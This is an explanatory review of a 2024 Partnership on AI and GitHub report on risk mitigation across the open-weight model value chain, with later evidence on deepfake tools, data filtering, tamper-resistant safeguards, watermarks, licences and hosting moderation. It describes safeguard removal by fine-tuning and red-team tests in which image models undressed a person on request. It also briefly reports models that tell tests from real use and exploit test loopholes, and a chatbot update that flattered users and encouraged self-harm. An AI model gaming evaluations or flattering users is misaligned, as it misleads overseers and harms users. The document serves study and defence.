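# Partnership on AI and GitHub's 2024 report on reducing the risks of open-weight AI models

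## What is the report, and why was it written?

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024), by Madhulika Srikumar, Kasia Chmielinski and Jiyoo Chang, is a 21-page report on the safety of AI models that anyone can download. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose partners include companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups, published it on 11 July 2024. It grew out of an in-person workshop that PAI held with GitHub, the code-hosting platform, on 11 April 2024. The report lists 15 safety practices and assigns each to one or more of four kinds of actor: model providers, who train and release models; model adapters, who modify them; hosting services, which distribute them; and application developers, who build them into products. These actors are part of the "value chain", a term the report borrows from the EU AI Act for everyone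 involved in building, adapting, distributing and using an AI system.

### Weights, access and marginal risk

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces for a given input. Inference means running the model to get outputs. Fine-tuning means training it on more data, which can make it safer or less safe depending on who does it and why.

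An open-weight model is a model whose provider has made its weights available for download. Srikumar and her co-authors call it an "open foundation model". *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), describes seven levels of openness. At one end are models that nobody outside the company can use. In the middle are models that outsiders reach through a website or an API, an interface that passes requests to the provider's servers, as with GPT-4 in 2023. At the other end are models such as EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, which came with weights, data and code and no limits on use. The brief counts a model as open if its weights are available for download, so it includes Meta's Llama 2, even though the licence restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

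Most of a provider's safety tools depend on keeping the model's weights private. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor and filter requests, suspend an account or take the model offline. Once people download the weights, they can run copies that the provider can't monitor or withdraw. Srikumar and colleagues note that the original developers have no real way to decommission systems that others have built on released weights. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the safeguards away. Thousands of variants with the safeguards deliberately removed are already on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Users can also get past a closed model's safeguards with prompts, and some providers sell fine-tuning through an API, but a closed provider that discovers abuse can still act to stop it.

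To judge how much worse open release makes things, most participants in the debate use the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of studies in which language models supplied "dangerous" information about bioweapons. The same information was on Wikipedia, so the models added little. In late 2023, they judged the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited" for many kinds of harm. They made an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, where researchers had documented the harm from open models much better.

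### The 2023 guidance

PAI had already published a position on the subject before the 2024 report. On 24 October 2023, a week before the first global AI safety summit in the UK, the Partnership on AI (2023) launched a voluntary framework for model providers at an event in London and opened it to public comment. The framework, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, contains 22 possible guidelines, from scanning for new risks to disclosing environmental impact. A grid determines which guidelines apply to a given model.

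One side of the grid divides models into three tiers of capability. The lowest tier covers specialised models with narrow uses, such as music generators. The middle tier covers models that produce convincing text, images, audio or video, including then-current chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama), along with some narrow scientific models whose misuse could do serious damage. The top tier, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", is for models well beyond the current state of the art. A provider should consider this tier if a model shows any of four signs: much stronger capabilities, far more computing power than is standard, evidence of self-learning beyond existing AI, or the ability to carry out commands and act directly in the world. The other side lists four types of release: open access, restricted access through an API or hosted service, closed development, and research release. A provider selects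 the combination that fits its model and receives a list of guidelines, many of which suggest minimum practices and recommend further ones.

The lists generally get longer as models become more capable and more available. The exception is frontier models with open access, for which PAI wrote no list. It instead advised providers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they had reason to be confident in their risk management. PAI added that open access "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

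Two months later, Bommasani and colleagues summarised this as a recommendation against open release for the most capable models. That is blunter than PAI's own wording, which postpones open release without ruling it out, but it seems a fair description of what a provider would have found on the website in 2023. PAI gave a company about to release frontier weights no guidelines to follow, only advice to do something else first, and had not specified what would count as an adequate safeguard.

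The guidance had another gap, which PAI acknowledged from the start, in that it addressed only model providers. PAI defended this choice by saying that providers have an outsized effect on everyone downstream and had little guidance of their own, and it promised to look next at how responsibility should be shared along the value chain. In public comments, respondents pointed out that responsibility for safety reached beyond providers as models became easier to obtain and adapt, according to PAI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024). The July 2024 report examines how to share that responsibility for open-weight models, and PAI revised the guidance itself that November.

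### The government request and two replies

The US government was asking about open weights at the same time. President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, handled the work. It published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in February, with a deadline of 27 March. NTIA asked several dozen questions, including whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and whether hosting services (it named Hugging Face and GitHub as examples) should host models that fail to meet certain safety standards.

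PAI and GitHub both replied two weeks before their workshop. The Partnership on AI (2024) asked the government to put special restrictions on open models only where the best available evidence showed they were necessary and proportionate to a risk that comes specifically from open weights. It also supported an open letter defending openness, which Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology led. In the same submission, it repeated its advice that frontier models should start with restricted access.

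PAI wanted evidence of extra risk before any special treatment of open models, yet it also wanted caution about frontier models whose risks nobody had yet measured. It explained that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly in frontier models, while release is irreversible and monitoring afterwards is hard. The two positions are consistent if irreversibility itself counts as a marginal risk, since a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't withdraw an open one. On that reading, PAI disagrees with the more relaxed defenders of openness about how much weight to give to unexpected dangers.

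GitHub (2024) favored openness more firmly. In its submission, it distinguished two kinds of risk. Reckless use is harm from misplaced trust, such as letting a biased system make decisions about people or deploying a model in a setting it isn't fit for. Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as fraud, hacking or harassment with deepfakes. GitHub argued that open weights add no risk of reckless use over closed models and may reduce it, because developers with access to the code, data and documentation can make better choices. It conceded that open weights add some risk of malicious use. States can train powerful models themselves, but smaller groups and individuals may not be able to, so a free download could make a real difference to them.

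GitHub nevertheless concluded that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. It argued that rules in one country would not stop misuse of models released in another, and that wide access builds resilience. Its example was software security, where many independent researchers find flaws and maintainers fix them, leaving hostile states fewer secret vulnerabilities to exploit. GitHub wrote that similar arguments extend to other malicious uses but did not develop them. It is hard to see what the equivalent of a software fix would be for a fake nude image of a real person.

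The report draws a good deal on this exchange. Srikumar and colleagues adopt the distinction between misuse and reckless use, citing GitHub's submission. They also keep PAI's advice on staged release, in which a provider widens access in steps and checks the effects each time. GitHub had also suggested that developers might consider staged release for "paradigm-shifting" models.

### The workshop and the evidence behind the report

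The workshop's stated purpose was to explore safeguards for state-of-the-art open-weight models and the roles of different actors. Twelve days later, on 23 April, PAI published a post titled "Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models", which the introduction to the July report links to. By then others were writing rules on the same questions. The EU's new AI Office was drafting codes of practice for general-purpose models, and US state legislatures were debating who should be liable when someone downstream changes a model.

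Srikumar and her co-authors label their central table, which matches the 15 practices to actors, "initial workshop consensus". The table is best read as a record of what a group of informed people thought reasonable in the spring of 2024. Srikumar and her co-authors ran no experiments and did not measure whether any practice works. They do not describe a vote or any other procedure for reaching agreement, and some cells of the table hold only a question mark, meaning that the idea "merits exploration". Although the table is meant to show which actors should carry out which practices, they list who is best suited to carry out particular practices among the questions that remain.

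The report relies on other people's work for support. Nine endnotes cite policy briefs, academic papers on accountability in AI supply chains and an investigation of "undressing" image services. Many of the practices come from PAI's own 2023 guidance. The appendix, which describes each practice, links repeatedly to comments that organisations had sent to the NTIA, including Meta, Mozilla, GitHub, Stanford and a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The acknowledgements name people from all of these except Meta, so the comments are not really an independent check on the workshop's conclusions.

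The acknowledgements name 28 people, whose employers include Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Stanford, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse. Nobody on the list comes from Meta, Google, Mistral or Stability AI, which between them released many of the best-known open-weight models. Nor does anyone come from Hugging Face or Civitai, the report's two examples of hosting services besides GitHub, or from any of its four examples of model adapters. The list combines workshop attendees with people who reviewed the text, and it is introduced by the word "including", so it may well be incomplete and the missing companies may still have taken part. PAI did have access to some of them. Staff from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sat in the working group for its 2023 guidance, which a Meta vice-president who was also vice-chair of PAI's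 board publicly praised. Still, if the list is roughly representative, a good part of the consensus about what large providers, adapters and hosts should do came from people who would not have to carry it out.

GitHub was better represented, with four people on the list, and its owner, Microsoft, had two more. The day the report came out, GitHub published a post titled *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), in which it counted about 1.6 million repositories of AI components, including models, on its platform. GitHub said policymakers often understand closed AI products better than open collaborations, and it welcomed the report as a way to correct that. The post also described GitHub's efforts to influence the EU AI Act and the US executive order.

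GitHub therefore had a commercial stake in how governments would treat open models and the platforms that host them. In its NTIA submission, it argued that services that let people run models without technical skill deserve close attention, especially those that make deepfakes. It also pointed out that it did not offer inference on the open models it hosted. The argument is reasonable, since far more people can use a finished app than can set up a model from its weights, but it would also have directed most of the attention to other companies.

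## What does the report ask of each actor?

Srikumar and colleagues first map the chain of groups involved in an open-weight model. Compute and cloud providers, such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, supply the hardware. Data providers, such as Common Crawl and LAION, assemble training datasets. The 15 practices cover the next four groups: model providers, hosting services, model adapters and application developers. Adapters include companies that get a model to run on different hardware and those that fine-tune one, such as the makers of Meditron, a version of Llama for medicine. Distribution platforms, such as app stores and social networks, carry the finished products and whatever people make with them. Users are the eighth group. Evaluation providers, such as METR and Stanford's HELM project, work at several stages, so the map shows them alongside the chain.

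The map shows the process as a straight line from hardware to users, but Srikumar and her co-authors stress that in practice some steps happen in parallel, some repeat and some never happen. One developer may build directly on the original weights, while another starts from a version that several strangers have fine-tuned in turn. Companies can also have more than one role. Meta trains Llama and runs a public chatbot, and Hugging Face distributes models and runs them for users.

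An actor's label is a poor guide to what it can do. A host that only offers model files for download can't see how people use them. If the same host runs the model on its own machines, it can monitor and block requests, much as an application developer can. Srikumar and colleagues therefore suggest that rules may need to consider the point at which an actor intervenes, as well as what kind of actor it is.

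Srikumar and her co-authors also want policy to separate misuse from reckless use, the distinction they took from GitHub. Suppose a clinic deploys a chatbot for a task nobody has tested it on. Better documentation and product-safety rules might well prevent the harm, because the clinic doesn't want to hurt anyone. But someone who strips out a model's safeguards to commit fraud will ignore the documentation. For deliberate misuse, they look to public-safety measures outside the model, such as biosecurity protocols and media literacy programmes.

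### The example of intimate imagery

The report's worked example is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. Model providers can choose training data responsibly and screen it for harmful content. Providers and adapters can add filters that block such images. Hosting services can act against models tailored to produce them. Application developers can detect the images and let users report them, and social media companies can limit their spread. These steps don't always happen in order, and which of them are useful depends on the incident.

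One company can do most of this itself when its model is closed. For example, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests to undress someone in a photograph, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). With open weights, the result depends on several organisations that may have had no contact with each other.

Later research suggests that a few of these actors matter much more than the rest. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a small number of models, including the Wan 2.x family, whose variants spread largely through a few platforms such as Civitai. People who adapt models matter too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that can be trained cheaply to teach an existing model a new face. The number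 of deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face rose sharply in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out, so the people adapting models depended on a provider's release. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of *Deepfakes on Demand*, 96% of the deepfake models targeted women.

Distribution platforms bring customers to "nudify" apps. YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to these apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue finding reported in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026).

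Misuse and reckless use are also harder to separate here than in the clinic example. A developer who puts an image editor online with no filter is reckless, and a person who uses it to make a fake nude image of a colleague is misusing it. Both contribute to the same incident, and a product-safety rule requiring the developer to add a filter would also hinder the abuser.

### The 15 practices

Srikumar and colleagues sort their practices into ten that prevent harm, two that detect it and three that respond to it. Their appendix lists one or more primary actors for each practice. For some, it also lists secondary actors, who should "consider, adapt, or support" the practice.

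| Group | Practice | Primary actors | Secondary actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Model providers | Model adapters |
| Prevent | Run internal and external safety evaluations | Model providers | Model adapters, application developers |
| Prevent | Disclose AI-generated content | Model providers, application developers | None |
| Prevent | Provide downstream guidance and tools | Model providers | Model adapters (hosting services could help to display it) |
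| Prevent | Publish a responsible AI licence | Model providers | None |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosting services | None |
| Prevent | Add safeguards for specific uses | Model adapters, application developers | None |
| Prevent | Stage the release | Model providers | None |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Model providers | Model adapters |
| Prevent | Release models with signatures or "fingerprints" | Model providers | None |
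| Detect | Monitor misuse, unintended uses and feedback | Model providers, application developers | Model adapters, hosting services |
| Detect | Set up incident reporting channels | Model providers, hosting services, application developers | Model adapters |
| Respond | Enforce consequences for violations | Hosting services, application developers | None |
| Respond | Set decommissioning and incident response policies | Model providers, hosting services | Model adapters |
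| Respond | Develop and follow transparency reporting standards | Model providers, hosting services, application developers | None |

The report's appendix lists model providers as primary for 12 practices, application developers for 6, hosting services for 5 and model adapters for 1. Adapters are secondary for another 7. The primary roles add up to more than the 15 practices because several practices have more than one primary actor.

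Srikumar and her co-authors write that adapters, hosts and application developers are "often overlooked" because providers get most of the attention. Their own list only partly corrects this, since providers are solely responsible for 7 practices, nearly half the total. But at least one of the other three groups leads on 8, which is a real change from PAI's 2023 guidance, which covered only providers. These counts treat every practice as equal, although moderating a platform with millions of models is a much bigger job than publishing a licence.

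The report asks little of adapters, which looks more questionable now than it did in 2024. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that organisations that compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models had become much more popular and now form a new layer between the original developers and users. Srikumar and colleagues had expected something like this and said that the adapter layer might deserve closer attention as it matured.

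The table has no column for compute providers, data providers or distribution platforms. It therefore lists no practices for a cloud company that rents hardware to a nudify service, or for LAION, even though model providers are supposed to filter the kind of data LAION assembles. Social media companies are also missing from the table, although they have a role in the imagery example.

### Testing, guidance and safeguards

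Safety evaluation means testing before release what harm a model could do. Providers of open-weight models also have to test whether someone could later remove the safeguards. One method is to deliberately fine-tune the model towards bad behaviour and see how badly it then behaves. Srikumar and colleagues also want providers to give outside researchers controlled access. They relay a proposal to judge the risk of abuse more strictly for open models than for closed ones, since providers have fewer ways to fix problems after an open model is released.

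That reasoning seems sound, but nobody has said how high the bar should be. Srikumar and her co-authors concede that the risk thresholds that might weigh against open release don't yet exist. They also concede that testing is expensive, testers can't anticipate every misuse, and outside testing can create risks of its own if providers manage it badly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that reliable testing before release has since become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

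Guidance for downstream developers mainly aims to reduce reckless use. Providers should tell developers what a model is for, where it fails and how to build on it safely, usually in a "model card" that accompanies the weights. They can also supply tools such as Llama Guard, a free model from Meta's Purple Llama project that developers can use to filter risky outputs. But guidance needs constant updating, and providers can't make anyone follow it.

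Model documentation often gives developers little guidance to follow. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face and analysed 265 that discussed ethical issues. Most described risks only briefly, and the little advice on reducing them wasn't concrete enough to act on. Information about training data has also become rarer. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Both findings weaken GitHub's argument that openness reduces reckless use, because it relied on developers having the data and documentation as well as the weights.

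Adapters lead only one practice, adding safeguards for specific uses, and they share that lead with application developers. A homework helper for children needs stricter filters than a tool for novelists, and the original provider can't know which one somebody will build. Srikumar and colleagues suggest application-specific filters, further training on human feedback, regular checks for safety and bias, and monitoring. They accept that small organisations may struggle with the cost and that developers can't foresee every misuse.

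On Hugging Face, very few developers seem to add safeguards. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined Spaces, the free demos that let anyone run a model in a browser. It collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 tasks and used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their outputs, and none checked the user's prompts or images. The language model may have missed some safeguards, but it would have to have missed a great many for checks to be common. The effort of building a check doesn't explain much, because the few Spaces that had one typically used a ready-made check from Stable Diffusion.

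### What hosts should do

Moderating hosted models is the only practice that falls to hosting services alone. Srikumar and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, a host reviews models already on its platform, largely in response to complaints. People report a model through a structured form, and the host checks whether the model violates its policies or the law and acts if it does. Reviewers also look at the model's documentation, its guidance for developers and any evidence of testing. The host should interpret licences consistently when someone requests a takedown, perhaps by listing the licences that are clear enough to act on.

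In the second version, which could replace or supplement the first, the host reviews documentation and guidance before it accepts an upload. The review would apply only to models that meet certain criteria, which the report does not specify, and the host would publish its checklist. The main advantage of reviewing early is that if a host waits for complaints, everyone who downloads the model in the meantime keeps a working copy.

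Review before upload is hard to schedule because developers often release new versions in quick succession, and some projects build a model in public from the start. Srikumar and her co-authors also worry that it could make the host a publisher instead of a neutral platform. A host that approves each upload can't as easily say that it didn't choose the material, so it may take on more legal responsibility. This worry is serious if a host has to approve everything, but much less so if it reviews a few dozen powerful models a year.

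A bigger weakness is that both versions rely heavily on paperwork. Neither list of checks requires the host to run the model, and someone who uploads a tool for making fake nude images of classmates can still write a complete, well-organised model card. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in a study of model marketplaces that Srikumar and colleagues link to, call moderating models a difficult policy problem, partly because of the content inside the models.

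When a host or application developer finds a violation, it can warn the user, demand changes, make the project harder to find, close the account or report severe cases to the authorities. Srikumar and colleagues concede that these measures depend on user accounts, so they work better against people who upload models than against people who download them.

Decommissioning policies set out when a host should stop offering a model and when a provider should end support or change the licence. Even if a host delists a model, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

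### What hosts have done

Civitai's May 2025 ban on models that generate the likeness of real people was a good test of that limit. The company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised on Discord to copy them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face by July.

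Delisting probably still made the models harder for casual users to find, but Civitai couldn't do much alone. Srikumar and colleagues ask all actors, in general terms, to share information about problems. Here, that could have meant Civitai sending Hugging Face a list of the banned files.

Hugging Face already had rules that covered much of this. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face forbids sexual content without explicit consent and tells users to reduce certain risks before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation material. The second rule is a form of review before upload, carried out by the uploader.

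Enforcement has been inconsistent. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the platform hosted such tools even though the company's executives had called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in an article. The publication's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that most of the users from the first investigation still appeared to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone.

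The AI Forensics study came out a month later. Besides reading the code of Spaces, Bouchaud and Semenzin asked nine of the leading image-editing models on the platform to undress an AI-generated woman. They used one plain six-word prompt, and seven models complied. The researchers then put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they logged 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 50 requests) targeted a minor.

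Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That claim is probably too strong, since users who get an error may reword the request and try again, and people refused by mainstream tools may be more likely to try an unknown Space. But the demand would be alarming even if the true share were half as large.

Governments reacted within days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood took the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos. In a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many such tools it had found and removed. According to her letter, the company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers'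 use of safeguards, but said it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform.

This defence has some merit, because each Space is a separate program with its own inputs and a single filter wouldn't suit them all. But Hugging Face supplies the computing power for these demos, and Srikumar and colleagues say that hosts which run models for users should monitor them directly. The company could start with the most popular image editors among its 1.5 million Spaces.

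The pattern is similar for models that could help hackers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed the safeguards. The company's policy bans models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October the company took down a model whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". It left up other models with similar marketing and didn't explain the difference.

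GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy has a fuller test for cases like these. The company considers how maintainers configure, describe and market a project, what it links to and what support they offer. This should catch a project that its maintainers promote for undressing people while sparing a general research tool. It would be less useful against the problem in the AI Forensics study, where most requests were sexual even though nothing about the Spaces invited them. There is little public evidence of how often GitHub enforces the policy, so its record is hard to compare with the other two.

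### Incident and transparency reports

Srikumar and colleagues ask providers, hosts and application developers to set up secure channels through which outsiders can report safety incidents. Staff should be able to report too, possibly with whistleblower protection. Companies could also send anonymised data to shared collections such as the AI Incident Database. Srikumar and colleagues concede that it is difficult to make people aware of a channel and get them to trust it enough to use it.

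People may not trust Hugging Face's reporting process, because reporting a model or Space opens a public discussion, as the site's *Moderation* page explains. That suits a complaint about a broken file, but a woman who finds a tool for making nude images of her may not want to discuss it in public. Hassan asks in the letter what other route a victim has. Shared databases can also grow without companies' help. For example, the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, relies on press coverage of the AI Forensics findings.

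Transparency reports would give regular totals for usage, violations and the action a company took, without identifying users. Srikumar and her co-authors admit that this is especially hard for open models, because nobody can count what people do on their own computers. They suggest that hosts, rather than providers, consider publishing the reports for these models. A host can at least count downloads, complaints and removals.

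Providers have become less transparent since 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may come from new scoring criteria and the addition of less transparent companies, but Meta's score halved. Usage and impact were among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so an open-weight developer can do well, but three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The index didn't score Hugging Face, GitHub or Civitai.

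## Do the recommended safeguards work once the weights are public?

Seven of the 15 practices depend heavily on how much control remains once people have their own copies of a model's weights. Srikumar and her co-authors knew this and listed weaknesses for all seven, but in 2024 they had little evidence of how serious each one was.

### Filtering the training data

Srikumar and colleagues asked providers to remove harmful material before training, including hate speech, explicit content and personal information. Their main example was child sexual abuse material. Providers can check files against databases of known abuse images and keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, so that a model is less likely to combine the two.

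When a model's weights are public, filtering harmful material out of its training data has an advantage over most safety training. Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests after it has already learned the harmful knowledge. That knowledge tends to remain, and a little more training can make it accessible again. If the model never learned it, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which requires good training data.

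O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers removed biology documents that might be relevant to bioweapons. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8 to 9% of documents. A milder version used a small classifier to put back harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

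The researchers then tested the models on "proxy" knowledge, fairly harmless facts related to dangerous biology. They first had to fix the standard test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on four-option questions. On the harder version, where a model can't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general abilities.

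The filtered models also learned little of the missing biology when the researchers fine-tuned them on it for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Those safeguards also quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to bioweapons, while the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

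Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in itself. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. They think data is the more likely bottleneck, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to create. That argument seems stronger for specialised biology than for subjects with plenty of tutorials online.

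The protection from filtering largely disappears when someone supplies the missing information while using the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models did well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

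O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right paper could also read it without the model. This is reassuring if the answer is in one abstract, but less so if the task requires finding and connecting hundreds of papers. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), nobody seems to have directly tested whether a large model with a search tool is much less useful for complex tasks when it has no built-in knowledge of the subject.

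Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of content than others. Earlier experiments that removed toxic text didn't consistently make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, hate speech, the first item on the 2024 report's list, is a poor target for filtering. The case for removing child abuse images doesn't depend on this, because the images are illegal and show real victims. But their experiment tested only text, so we can't infer from it how well filtering protects an image model.

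Casper and colleagues consider the question open for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also report that one attempt to filter dangerous material for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, didn't work. Casper and O'Brien led both papers, so the survey isn't an independent assessment of filtering, although it includes unfavorable results.

### Safeguards built into the model

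The 2024 report recommended that providers build in content filters and limits on outputs. It also recommended research into safeguards that are hard to remove, such as "self-destructing" models that stop working if someone tampers with them.

Two years later, research is still well short of this. Casper and colleagues found that developers of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more. When other teams test the same kinds of defence, the best last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make them harder to remove.

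Providers also rarely publish the tests that would show how expensive it is. The survey identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

Built-in safeguards are still very useful to developers who want to keep them. A small company building a tutoring app can start from a model that already refuses most dangerous requests. But the Wikipedia experiment shows that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken some safeguards, so the company should repeat the safety tests after its own changes instead of relying on the provider's results.

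### Labelling AI-generated content

Srikumar and her co-authors wanted providers to add watermarks to their models' output, and application developers to add labels that people can see or hear. Watermarking software can, for example, slightly bias a model's choice of words to create a pattern that a detector recognises. It usually runs alongside the model, and the 2024 report acknowledged that anyone with the weights can run the model without it. The report also said that no robust method existed for watermarking text, even from closed models, though techniques for images, audio and video looked more promising.

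Putting the watermark into the weights makes it harder to remove, but not impossible. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that users can strip or bypass labelling even when it is part of the model. Their warning has some credibility because Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open weights, helped write the framework.

Watermarks can still help a newspaper or an advertising agency that wants to be honest about its images, and they will catch some people who don't bother to remove them. But a platform might treat a missing watermark as a sign that a picture is real, which would help the people who removed it.

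### Fingerprints

A fingerprint identifies the model itself, whereas a label identifies what a model produced. The 2024 report suggested releasing models with "digital signatures or 'fingerprints'" so that others could trace where a model came from and find the source of misuse. It treated the two as one practice, but they serve different purposes. A digital signature lets a developer check that a file is exactly what the provider released. Any change to the file breaks the match, so a signature can expose a tampered download but can't trace a modified copy. Tracing one requires a fingerprint that remains recognisable after the model is modified.

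Casper and colleagues describe several ways to mark a model. A provider can train it to respond distinctively to particular inputs, or add a faint pattern across its weights. Marks that are harder to notice are often easier to destroy. Other methods need no mark. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

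These methods could help hosting services more than the 2024 report suggested. When users moved banned Civitai models to Hugging Face, file matching could have found exact copies, and ancestry tests might have found altered ones. Neither method would identify who uses a model in private. A fingerprint can link a harmful model to the company that first trained it, but that company may have had no part in the harm.

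### Licences that forbid harmful use

Srikumar and colleagues suggested that providers publish a licence that bans harmful uses, and perhaps make users accept it before downloading. They acknowledged that usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence, that enforcement costs money, and that restrictions may drive users towards models with fewer conditions, which may also be less safe.

Most providers still don't restrict use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the models it examined had custom licences with rules on acceptable use. Another 3.4% belonged to Google's Gemma family, which has a separate use policy. The paper argues that a provider can't simply add such rules to a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0, for example, grants rights too broad to allow them.

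*Apertus 1.5*, a Swiss open-weight model, is released under Apache 2.0, but its developers record each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy before the download, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). This is close to what the 2024 report proposed, but it combines an open license with a use policy, which the other paper considers incompatible. The developers do not claim that the arrangement is legally sufficient.

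People who build on a model also tend not to pass on its licence restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets to models on Hugging Face and on to applications on GitHub. When a model had a licence written specifically for machine learning, which can forbid uses such as surveillance, the application kept that type of licence in only 4.2% of cases.

An application's own code can have a different licence while the model inside it remains under the original terms, so that figure doesn't mean that 96% of applications broke the law. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), which also looks for Responsible AI Licences that disappear from later versions, treats these breaks as signs of risk and not as proven violations. Still, the restrictions wouldn't deter a fraudster, and a careful developer who checks only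 the application's licence will often not learn that they exist.

### Monitoring

Companies can monitor requests only to models they run themselves. For models that people run on their own hardware, the 2024 report suggests only that providers follow public forums and social media, and that hosting services respond to reports of abuse by making harmful models harder to find.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It couldn't have replaced the copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that people had already downloaded. By the time of the survey by Casper and colleagues, that model had over 3 million downloads a month.

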